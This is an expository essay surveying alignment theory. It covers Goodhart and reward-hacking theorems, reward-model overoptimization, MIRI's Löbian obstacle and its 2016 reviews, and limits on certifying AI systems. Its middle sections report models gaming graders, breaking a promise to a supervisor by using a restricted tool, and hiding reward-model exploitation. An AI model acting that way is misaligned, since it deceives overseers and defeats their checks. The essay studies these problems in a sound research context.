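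Their practical advice is bolder than this. They write that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized", but the second half doesn't follow from the first. Showing that optimizing a proxy is unsafe also requires evidence about which policies training finds. They cite some from 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which optimizing hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem does support their more careful conclusion that engineers have to prevent hacking by limiting the possible policies or the amount of optimization, because a nearly correct proxy gives no guarantee by itself.

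### Light and heavy tails

How much optimization is too much depends on the errors in the proxy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as

$$U = V + X,$$

where $V$ is the true value of an outcome and $X$ is the error. They then ask what $V$ is likely to be when $U$ is very high.

Suppose first that $V$ and $X$ are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone who learns that an outcome scored $t$ should expect half of that score to be real:

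$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = t] = \frac{\text{Cov}(U,V)}{\text{Var}(U)}\, t = \frac{t}{2}.$$

The proxy always overestimates the true value, but outcomes with higher scores are always better on average, so optimizing harder never becomes useless.

In the next case, the true value $V$ is still normally distributed, but the error has a heavy tail, which means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. A standard example is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

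| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the expected true value rises to about 1, then falls toward zero, roughly as $4/t$. The fall is due to the heavier tail rather than the larger spread, because a normal error with the same variance of 3 would give an expected true value of $t/4$, which keeps growing.

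A score of 100 is the sum of a true value and an error. With normal errors, a true value near 50 and an error near 50 are far more likely than a true value of 0 and an error of 100, because one extreme value is much less likely than two moderate ones under a normal distribution. With heavy-tailed errors, one enormous error is much more likely than a true value of even 10, so almost every outcome that scores 100 has an ordinary true value and a very large error.

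Kwa and colleagues study what happens to the expected true value when outcomes are selected for ever higher scores and the error in the score is independent of the true value. They prove, for a wide class of distributions, that if the error's tail is heavy enough compared with that of the true value, the expected true value returns to what it would be without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

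The proxy contains error and someone optimizes it hard in both columns of the table. The proverb applies the same warning to both, which is misleading when the error is normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the tail of the error determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak version of the law, in which too much optimization is useless, from a strong one, in which it is harmful. "Catastrophic Goodhart" is only the weak version, because the person ends up no worse off than with no optimization.

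### The penalty for drifting from the original model

Engineers who train language models on human feedback already limit optimization. They start from a base model and subtract a penalty when the trained model's behavior drifts away from it. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model's distribution of outputs $P$ and the base model's distribution $Q$:

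$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Training then maximizes the expected proxy reward minus $\beta D_{\text{KL}}$, where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the base model. People hope that the reward model's errors will be small near the base model.

The theorem shows that this hope can fail when the proxy reward has a heavy tail. Suppose the trained model copies the base model almost all the time but, with probability $10/t$, produces an output with a proxy reward above $t$. These rare outputs add at least 10 to the average reward. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare they were in the base model:

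| Reward threshold $t$ | Chance under the trained model | KL cost if the base chance is $1/t^3$ | KL cost if the base chance is $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10 |

With the exponential tail, the required drift from the base model stays near 10 however large $t$ is. With the heavy tail, it shrinks toward zero, so a model can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily little drift. If the true value has a light tail, a model that drifts so little can't be much better than the base model, and all the extra reward is error.

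If the true value and the error are independent and both have light tails, the penalty works as intended. As engineers weaken it, the expected true value of the best policy grows without limit, provided the true value has no upper bound.

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post that presented the result on the forum LessWrong, described such a policy as "impossible" to tell from the base model by watching its actions. A reader objected that training would have to come across the enormous rewards to learn from them, and that anyone looking at the rewards would see them at once. The reply called this "a fair criticism" and changed "impossible" to "difficult". Kwa and colleagues also say that training may not find these policies even where they exist, and that a reward function with an upper limit rules them out. But an agent that trades stocks with a capped reward, for example,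 would have no reason to care about very large gains or losses.

They then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each of two open models and, for the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. With Starling, a policy that used the highest-reward input they found 1 percent of the time would drift by 13.35 units and gain only about 0.02 in reward, too little to justify the drift. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and they warn that future rewards based on real-world outcomes, such as profits, may well have heavy tails.

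So the alarming half of the theorem doesn't seem to apply to the reward models they tested. The reassuring half may not apply either, because it needs the error to be independent of the true value, which the post calls "pretty unrealistic". Kwa and colleagues show with a counterexample that it isn't enough for the error to have a light tail and average zero at every true value. In their example, the proxy makes large errors on ordinary outcomes, with true values between −1 and 1, and no errors on any others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from misjudged ordinary outcomes. The limit of the expected true value is 1, not 0 as they state, because the best ordinary outcomes need the least error to reach a high score. Their point stands, since the expected value still stops growing. Strangely, the proxy does badly here because it is perfectly accurate about excellent outcomes. *The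 Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formalization that doesn't assume independence.

### Reward models under pressure

By then researchers had measured overoptimization directly. In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

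They fitted simple formulas to the gold score, using the distance $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ from the original model. One formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one, and the other is for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the first formula gives a gold score that peaks at 2.5 when $d$ is 5 and returns to zero when $d$ is 10. An engineer can use such a curve to estimate when to stop optimizing, but can't get that estimate from any of the three theorems.

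The curves are also hard to reconcile with the theorem about tails. Light-tailed errors that are independent of true value should not produce overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues found overoptimization, and Kwa and colleagues found light tails in open reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true value are not independent, because outputs that exploit the reward model's mistakes tend to have features that people dislike. They also mention that the OpenAI reward models behind the 2023 curves may have had heavier tails than the open ones. The falling gold score needs explaining because of the theorem, whereas someone who knew only the proverb would have taken it as one more confirmation. The theorem also suggests a follow-up experiment, which is to measure how a reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answer.

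### Models that track the grader

More recent experiments examine what the trained model has learned to pursue. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, studies reward-seeking, in which a model does what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a reward model or an automatic test. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggests that a grader rewards even ones, and the model answers 4.

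A reward-seeking model and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. The difficulty resembles the one about inferring a person's preferences, since behavior alone fits both accounts. Højmark and colleagues get around it by changing what the model believes. They train one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the grader rewards one feature and another authority prefers the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If $f$ is the feature, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other authority, the measure is

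$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where each rate is how often that copy's output shows the feature. They don't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may suspect a test and choose the answer it thinks the testers want.

They applied the method to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Some tests used harmless matters of coding style. Over the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers, while conflicts between two other authorities showed little change. In a more worrying test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then can't finish its task without the tool. The paper version, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark,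 Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports how often the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Model believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Model believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87 percent figure is close to the late model's rate before it had read any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior. That is encouraging as long as a grader is present and does reward honesty, but it also means the good behavior could disappear when the model thinks nobody is grading.

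Højmark and colleagues also tested the measure on models whose tendencies they knew. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests had a mean gap of 86 points in the grader's favor, against 33 for the original. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression of how well the training had worked. On a set of short programming tasks, models trained to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership each showed the largest gap for the authority they had been trained to flatter.

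These results come from one training run without safety training, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. They don't show how often a released model acts this way. Skalse and colleagues' theorem proves only that misleading policies exist for almost any proxy, but the experiments suggest that more reinforcement learning can produce a model that would choose them if it knew what the grader rewards. The experiments also make the assumption of independent errors look even less realistic, because a model that pays attention to the grader has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes.

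### Whether the theorems changed practice

The KL penalty, the main safeguard against overoptimization, came before all three theorems. Engineers were using it on language models by 2019, and some were already adjusting it during training to keep the drift near a target. They suspected, without needing a proof, that a reward model would be unreliable far from its training data.

The theorems also did not create the present concern about reward hacking. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that it "has usually been avoidable in practice". More recently, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into their code. Researchers now mostly use "reward hacking" for this kind of behavior. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* includes the example of a model that inserts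 "this response deserves a high score" into text that another model will grade. Skalse and colleagues instead defined hackability as a relation between two reward functions, regardless of how any model behaves.

There is better evidence that measurements have changed what companies do. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, describe an exercise in which four teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it did so. They say methods from the exercise "informed future production audits". Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking during training and not only after release, and OpenAI says it is continuing the research with Apollo, so an experiment has at least prompted a plan.

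The theorems have had more effect on research and argument. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of reward models because they had proved that the tails mattered. *AI ALIGNMENT IS NEITHER SOLVABLE NOR SUFFICIENT* (Großmann, 2026) cites Skalse and colleagues for the formal claim that optimizing a proxy can reduce the true reward, and Gao and colleagues for the demonstration that it does. An engineer could apply the theorem about tails by checking the largest rewards a new reward model gives before relying on a KL penalty, and capping the reward if the rewards look heavy-tailed.

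## Obstacles from mathematical logic and the expert reviews of 2016

The shutdown theorems and the theorems about Goodhart's law concern what an agent pursues. Mathematical logic raises the separate problem of whether an agent can trust its own reasoning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, worked on this problem for several years, and in 2016 a funder asked twelve experts to judge MIRI's recent results. Many of the reviews are public, along with MIRI's replies and its forecasts of what the reviewers would say.

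### Why a reasoner can't vouch for its own proofs

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which a computer can derive theorems mechanically. Call one such system S. Anyone who relies on S assumes that it is sound, meaning that whatever S proves is true. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that if S is consistent and includes ordinary arithmetic, it can't prove its own consistency. In 1955 Martin Löb proved something stronger, for any statement $A$:

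$$\text{if } S \text{ proves } \big(\text{Prov}_S(A) \rightarrow A\big), \text{ then } S \text{ proves } A.$$

Here $\text{Prov}_S(A)$ means "S proves $A$". So S can vouch for its proofs of $A$ only if it can prove $A$ anyway.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's in a few steps. Suppose S proves the statement "if S proves $A$, then $A$ is true". Let T be S with the added axiom "$A$ is false". T can then prove that S does not prove $A$. But if T were inconsistent, S would prove $A$ by contradiction, so T can prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. T is therefore inconsistent, so S proves $A$.

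In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, the mathematician Weaver (2013) describes what this means for a machine that may act only on what it has verified. Suppose a machine controls a dam and may open the gate only after proving that the town below will stay dry. It builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant reports that it has found the proof. The machine now knows that S proves the town will stay dry, but it can't conclude from this that the town will stay dry. It has to check every line of the proof itself, although it already knows the result. Sometimes it can't do this, because the argument that a proof exists is short but the proof is far too long to check.

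Weaver built on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff about a machine that replaces itself with an improved version. The machine has to show that its successor will do only safe things. If both act only on proofs in the formal system S, the first machine has to prove in S that whatever its successor proves safe is safe, and S can't prove this about itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. The first machine can't check each proof instead, because the successor hasn't written them yet, and a machine that could predict them all would already be as capable as its successor.

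### Partial ways around it

One remedy is to give the successor a weaker system. A machine that reasons in S plus the axiom "S is sound" can trust a successor that reasons in S. But the successor lacks the extra axiom, so it can't trust a copy of itself. A machine that starts with a stack of 100 such axioms can trust a chain of 100 successors, each able to prove a little less than the one before.

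Another remedy is to let the machine act on "S proves $A$" just as it would act on $A$. Weaver shows that this solves the problem of the assistant but not some related ones. Suppose the machine must verify that the town will stay dry on every future day. It may show that for each day $n$, S proves the town stays dry on day $n$, but be unable to prove that the town stays dry on every day.

He proves that no consistent system of this kind can always take that last step. S can show that, for every $n$, it proves the statement "the number $n$ does not encode a proof in S that 0 = 1." Either $n$ doesn't encode such a proof, which a mechanical check confirms, or it does, in which case S is inconsistent and proves everything. If S could then conclude that no number encodes such a proof, it would have proved its own consistency.

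This is an impossibility theorem, and Weaver responds by replacing truth with a weaker notion. He calls a statement assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. For statements about assertibility, he gives up the classical rule that every statement is either true or false. The resulting system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, but it doesn't include the general principle that assertible statements are true.

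Too much self-trust also causes trouble. Suppose a machine must eventually press a button, but may wait if it is sure that a later version of itself will press it. If every version trusts the next to follow the same rule, they all wait and none ever presses the button. After a MIRI workshop on these problems, the post *Vingean Reflection* reported that existing solutions handled both this paradox and the Löbian obstacle but were "by no means satisfactory".

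In the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), MIRI researchers Fallenstein and Soares say that real machines are unlikely to act only on formal proofs, but that they study proofs because proofs seem to be the best formal model of abstract reasoning available.

### The 2016 review

The foundation Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI and found MIRI's work hard to evaluate. MIRI submitted five results that it considered noteworthy. According to Open Philanthropy, the eight external reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The four internal reviewers were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei.

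Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five external and four internal reviews of the three papers that were already public. The external reviewers had to assess how new each result was, how hard it would be for someone else to derive, and how much it explained about good reasoning when a reasoner can't work out every consequence of what it knows. The internal reviewers also had to assess whether the work addressed a real obstacle to safe AI.

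Each of these papers offered a partial way around an obstacle rather than an impossibility theorem, although one began with a small impossibility result. The reviews are therefore evidence of how outsiders judge research motivated by impossibility theorems, but only weak evidence of how they judge the theorems themselves.

### The reflection paper

The most admired of the three was Fallenstein and Kumar's *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015). HOL is a logic used in software that checks mathematical proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar obtained a principle of the form "if $A$ is provable, then $A$" by assuming that an enormous infinite set exists. They used this set to build a model of HOL inside HOL. Everything that HOL proves is true in the model, and they made sure that $A$ means the same inside the model as outside, so if HOL proves $A$, then $A$ is true. This doesn't contradict Löb's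 theorem, because the outer system assumes more than the inner one. Each further layer of trust requires another such set.

The motivating problem is software that rewrites itself, such as an operating system that may change its own code but must never overwrite a particular file. The external reviewer called the results "an important milestone" toward the formal analysis of systems that partly understand themselves. The reviewer estimated that about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that nobody had tried the method on a self-updating program, and that a necessary part, a working proof checker inside HOL, seemed to be missing.

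Both internal reviewers respected the work. One called it "a meaningful step forward" if the obstacle was real, and the other considered it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. But they doubted that practical AI would ever face the obstacle. The first reviewer expected that a machine would avoid it by reasoning with probabilities and judging its own reliability from the kind of evidence people use. The second, who felt "really unexcited about this as safety research," expected future AI to rely on heuristics and use logic only where it helped. This reviewer also saw easier solutions for a machine that did reason by proof, such as adding axioms for any finite number of successors or letting the machine improve one component at a time.

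The reviewers doubted the paper's scope because they expected that real systems wouldn't satisfy the assumptions behind the obstacle. They didn't dismiss the paper as trivial or already known.

### Two papers on mathematical uncertainty

The other two papers dealt with uncertainty about mathematics. Nobody knows the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π, so it seems sensible to assign a probability of about 1/10 to its being 7. But in ordinary probability theory that probability has to be 0 or 1, because the digit follows from the definition of π. A theory for reasoners with limited time has to relax this requirement.

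*Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives an algorithm whose probabilities respect logical relationships between statements. For example, the probabilities of claims known to exclude one another never add up to more than 1. One external reviewer objected that the algorithm takes absurdly long to run and that users can't tell how good its early estimates are. After glancing at other MIRI papers, this reviewer called their authors "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", but was enthusiastic about the general area. The other external reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and wanted natural examples where the algorithm did better than earlier ones.

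The internal reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* found it much better written than the average conference submission but questioned its connection to safety. A machine that misses some mathematical pattern can still be safe if it accounts for its own uncertainty. But the paper's guarantee concerns only what happens eventually, so a machine could meet it while assigning full confidence to something false for a very long time. The objection is sound because people have to rely on a machine's answers after a finite amount of thinking.

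The third paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, is about how a machine can learn from past results when some take longer and longer to arrive. Normally a learner can follow several forecasters and, in the long run, do nearly as well per step as whichever turns out best. The small impossibility result in this paper is that a learner cannot do this when delays are unbounded.

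Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and repeats the result 10 times, then tosses again and repeats the new result 100 times, then 1,000 times, and so on, revealing each result only at the end of its run. The sensible forecast is 50 percent throughout, which gives a squared-error penalty of 0.25 per step. But after a long run of heads, a forecaster who always says "heads" has been right at least 90 percent of the time, for an average penalty of at most about 0.1. Compared with that forecaster, the sensible one has a regret of at least 0.15 per step. The same is true of "tails" after a long run of tails, so the regret per step never settles to zero.

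One external reviewer called this result "trivial to see", meaning only that the proof was easy, but also said that it had not appeared in the literature before. The other external reviewer doubted that the example justified abandoning the usual measure of regret. Before the coins are tossed, the 50 percent forecast has a lower expected penalty than either constant forecast, so it looks bad only compared with a forecaster who got lucky.

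The paper then pursues a weaker goal. It assumes that one of the forecasters makes the best possible predictions from the available evidence, and gives an algorithm whose predictions approach that forecaster's. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Another found gaps in the proof, and thought it almost "self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power in answering a question that arises only because computing power is limited. The internal reviewer thought the paper hardly addressed the real difficulty, because to assume such a forecaster exists is already to assume that what works on short computations will work on long ones.

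### Soares's replies

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, accepted much of this. He agreed that the delay paper was a small result and that its proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications. He also explained why one suggested alternative, a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records, would not work. In the coin example, after a long run of heads, that method puts nearly all its weight on the forecaster who always says "heads".

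He also said that neither paper on mathematical uncertainty was compelling on its own. MIRI was interested in the finding that the simplest way of respecting logical relationships is incompatible with the simplest way of learning from patterns. The reviewers received the papers separately, so they had little chance to judge that finding.

Soares gave a more ambitious answer to the point about heuristics. If heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, he wrote, "then the approximation probably won't work too well either." This is true when the approximation inherits whatever caused the ideal version to fail. But the Löbian obstacle comes from requiring a proof before acting, so the theorem doesn't apply to a machine that accepts 99.9 percent confidence instead of a proof. Soares noted that people more or less trust themselves most of the time, and he agreed that principled probabilistic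 reasoning probably wouldn't run into the same problem.

A weaker version of his argument still holds. If a machine rewrites itself 1,000 times, and each rewrite independently has a 99.9 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is only about 37 percent. The machine would need either far more confidence in each rewrite or a way to notice and undo mistakes. This is a real engineering problem, but it comes from accumulating errors, not from Löb's theorem.

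So far the reviewers' forecast has held up. Current self-improving coding agents edit their own code and favor the changes that score best on programming tests, without needing a proof that a change is safe. But Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's score on such tests is a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement. Judging a successor is therefore still difficult, now because its potential is hard to measure.

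Soares also rejected the proposed workarounds. MIRI had tried the modular approach and "quickly found that it doesn't help". He granted that adding axioms for a finite number of successors would work in a sense, but MIRI wasn't planning to build machines that reason only by proof. It treated the obstacle as a sign of a gap in the theory of reasoning, which a workaround for the obstacle alone would not fill.

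If the obstacle is only a clue, showing that engineers can avoid it doesn't show that it is unimportant. But the claim that it matters becomes much harder to test, because someone has to explain why this clue is more promising than others. Soares said that the choice rested on mathematical intuition, and that the reasoning behind such intuitions is "really difficult" to transfer. He suggested that outsiders could judge these intuitions better once MIRI had a record of solving problems or failing to. That is a fair standard, but a funder who has to decide now can't use it.

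The obstacle did attract some researchers not concerned with self-improving machines. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves in this way, and proposes two that stay consistent. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use the standard logics to model agents, so the paper gives Löb's theorem a use that doesn't depend on how AI is built.

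### Forecasts made in advance

Before the reviews began, Soares sent Open Philanthropy his probabilities that an external reviewer would find each paper good, "meh" or bad. His forecasts included a fourth submission, an unpublished draft called *Optimal Predictors*.

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | Actual reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection in HOL | 10% | 65% | 25% | Very favorable |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Both reviewers unimpressed |
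| Unbounded delays | 8% | 57% | 35% | Both reviewers unfavorable |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |

Soares correctly predicted that reviewers would complain about unclear motivation and about ignoring standard methods. He was wrong about the reflection paper, and he had said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws.

MIRI also warned that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, lukewarm reviews would be weak evidence of the work's quality. The reflection paper is evidence against this warning, because a reviewer with the right background recognized the achievement from the paper alone. However, that reviewer judged the paper as a contribution to proof-checking software, a field with its own standards. The two internal reviewers who judged it as safety research were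 much less enthusiastic.

Before the reviews, Yudkowsky had also written a statement about MIRI's method, in which he said that progress in AI safety at that stage consisted mostly of "conceptual clarity". His example was Armstrong's correcting term for agents that can be shut down. The term failed, but people learned from it what a solution would need. He predicted that methods that eventually work will have simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He took difficult-looking results from MIRI as a sign that MIRI was still confused.

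This is a reasonable warning against judging results by how hard they were to prove. But simple ideas can also be shallow, and Yudkowsky's account gives outsiders no way to tell shallow ideas from deep ones before someone uses them. The external reviewers had estimated how hard the results were to produce, which is unimportant on Yudkowsky's view. One estimated that the delay paper's main results would take a student a day or two, and another that the reflection paper would take a rare specialist well under a year of full-time work.

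### The grant and Dewey's assessment

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It likened the total output it had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

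The selection of papers may have made MIRI look weaker than it was. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff, to see what more hires might contribute. It also didn't review a paper on how agents can learn to predict one another, which Soares expected to do best and gave at least a 40 percent chance of being rated "good".

Despite "strong reservations" about the research, it gave MIRI $500,000, but decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It made the grant because its assessment was uncertain, few others had worked on these risks for so long, and MIRI had been early to explain the problem of aligning AI with human values. Another reason was that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

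Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment in 2017 after studying the agenda for about 100 hours. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. He thought a mature version of MIRI's theory would have about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI if there were little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10 percent to account for other approaches, especially training machines to reason in ways that people approve of. He still thought MIRI should have enough money to continue at its current size, because few others would do this work and it might matter.

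Dewey also considered whether AI researchers were undervaluing the work because MIRI wrote in an unfamiliar way and stood outside academia. He thought this explained some of their lack of interest but not most of it. The reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, and some had praised the reflection paper. Researchers had taken up other topics MIRI promoted, including machines that accept correction. But he thought philosophers had undervalued MIRI's work on decision theory for social reasons, so he didn't think outside opinion was always reliable.

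Soares replied that MIRI expected a better basic theory to help with many kinds of failure at once, so it didn't choose problems by matching each one to a particular disaster. He compared early design mistakes in AI to a 1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. He also admitted that he had explained the research badly. When Dewey asked which specific failures it would prevent, Soares had tried to answer directly instead of saying that this was the wrong test. Dewey's later written account of the research contained many misunderstandings that Soares hadn't noticed.

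### Logical induction and what MIRI did next

The fifth result in the 2016 review was still unpublished, and only Dewey and Christiano had assessed it. It became *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, which combines the aims of the two papers on mathematical uncertainty.

The algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a market. Every day it sets prices for shares in mathematical statements, and a share pays $1 if its statement is proved and nothing if it is refuted. The traders are fast computer programs that look for patterns in the prices. The algorithm must set prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose it kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for one distant digit after another. A trader could keep selling those shares and earn an average of about 20 cents on each, so the price has to settle near 10 cents.

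Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this condition, though theirs is far too slow to use. They also showed that the algorithm comes to assign a probability near 1 to the claim that its own axioms produce no contradiction in any proof up to an enormous length. Gödel's theorem allows this growing confidence, although it rules out a proof of complete consistency. The result supports the internal reviewer's expectation that probabilistic reasoners would escape the obstacle, and Soares's claim that the two unimpressive papers were worth more together than apart.

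MIRI pointed to discussions of the paper on two mathematics blogs. Open Philanthropy received a "very positive review" of the paper from a machine learning researcher regarded as outstanding in that field. Largely because of this review, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years in 2017, although it was still skeptical because of most of its advisers' opinions. In 2019 it added about $2.65 million over two years and said that its view of the basic arguments for and against funding MIRI had changed little.

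MIRI had already started to change direction in May 2016, when it announced a second agenda closer to machine learning. In 2018 it said it would keep most of its newer research private, and in 2020 it reported that this research had largely failed. By 2024 it had put policy and public communication ahead of technical work, because it no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time.

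## Proofs that alignment as a whole is impossible

Some researchers go further than MIRI's pessimism and claim to have proved that nobody can solve alignment, or that nobody could confirm a solution. They start from firmly established theorems about what computers can check. A single exception is enough to refute a result about every AI system, even though such a result may look harder to dismiss than one about shutdown buttons or reward models.

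### Programs that no checker can judge

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had written such a checker and named it `stops`. A programmer could then write this:

```
contrary:
    if stops(contrary): repeat forever
    otherwise: stop
```

If the checker answers that `contrary` stops, `contrary` runs forever, and if the checker answers that `contrary` runs forever, `contrary` stops. Either answer is wrong, so no checker can be right about every program. Computer scientists call a question undecidable when no program answers it correctly in every case.

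In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to everything that programs do. No program can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a control program will ever open the gate of a dam. Someone who wants to know whether another program `p`, which has no access to the gate, will stop could give the checker these two lines:

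```
run p
open the gate
```

The gate opens exactly if `p` stops, so the gate checker would answer Turing's question, which no program can do.

Both theorems allow a checker to be right about a great many programs. A checker can avoid ever being wrong if it sometimes answers "can't tell" instead of "safe" or "unsafe". Engineers can also avoid writing programs that the checker can't classify. For example, if every loop in a program repeats a fixed number of times, it is easy to verify that the program stops.

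Any conclusion about alignment from Rice's theorem depends on first showing that the theorem covers AI systems. A program with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many states, so a checker could in principle run it until a state repeats. This is impractical, because even 300 bits of memory allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. But it means that for real systems the question is usually how long checking takes, not whether it is possible.

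Two further invalid inferences are easy to miss. Even if no procedure can check every system, people may still be able to check the one they want to use. And a system that nobody can check may still be aligned, just as a bridge that no engineer has inspected may be sound.

### Soundness, completeness and speed

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) makes the most careful of the recent arguments. It argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems can be sound, complete and tractable all at once when alignment means behaving well on an unlimited range of inputs. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one certifies every aligned system, and a tractable one has a running time that grows only moderately with the size of the system.

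The first of two theorems concerns procedures that are sound and complete. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete. A fast method for checking every such network would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. For systems that can run any program, Agarwal applies Rice's theorem, but adds that deployed language models are not strictly such systems, because their memory and numerical precision are limited.

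The second theorem concerns procedures that are sound and fast. A fast procedure can test only a limited number of inputs, and a system that passes all the tests might still misbehave on an untested input. A sound procedure therefore cannot certify the system, even if it is aligned.

Agarwal illustrates this with a system that has a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 for inputs above $\theta$ and 0 for the rest, and it counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Systems with $\theta = 0.04$ and $\theta = 0.06$ differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries no input there can't tell them apart. But a tester who knows the standard can separate them with one test, at 0.05. Agarwal also derives that a tester with $n$ questions must wrongly reject aligned systems over a range of $\theta$ at least $1/(2(n+1))$ wide, but this bound holds only if someone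 sets the standard after the tester has chosen the questions.

A language model is a better example than this toy system. It might behave well on every prompt anyone tries but badly after one odd phrase, and nobody would know which phrase to try.

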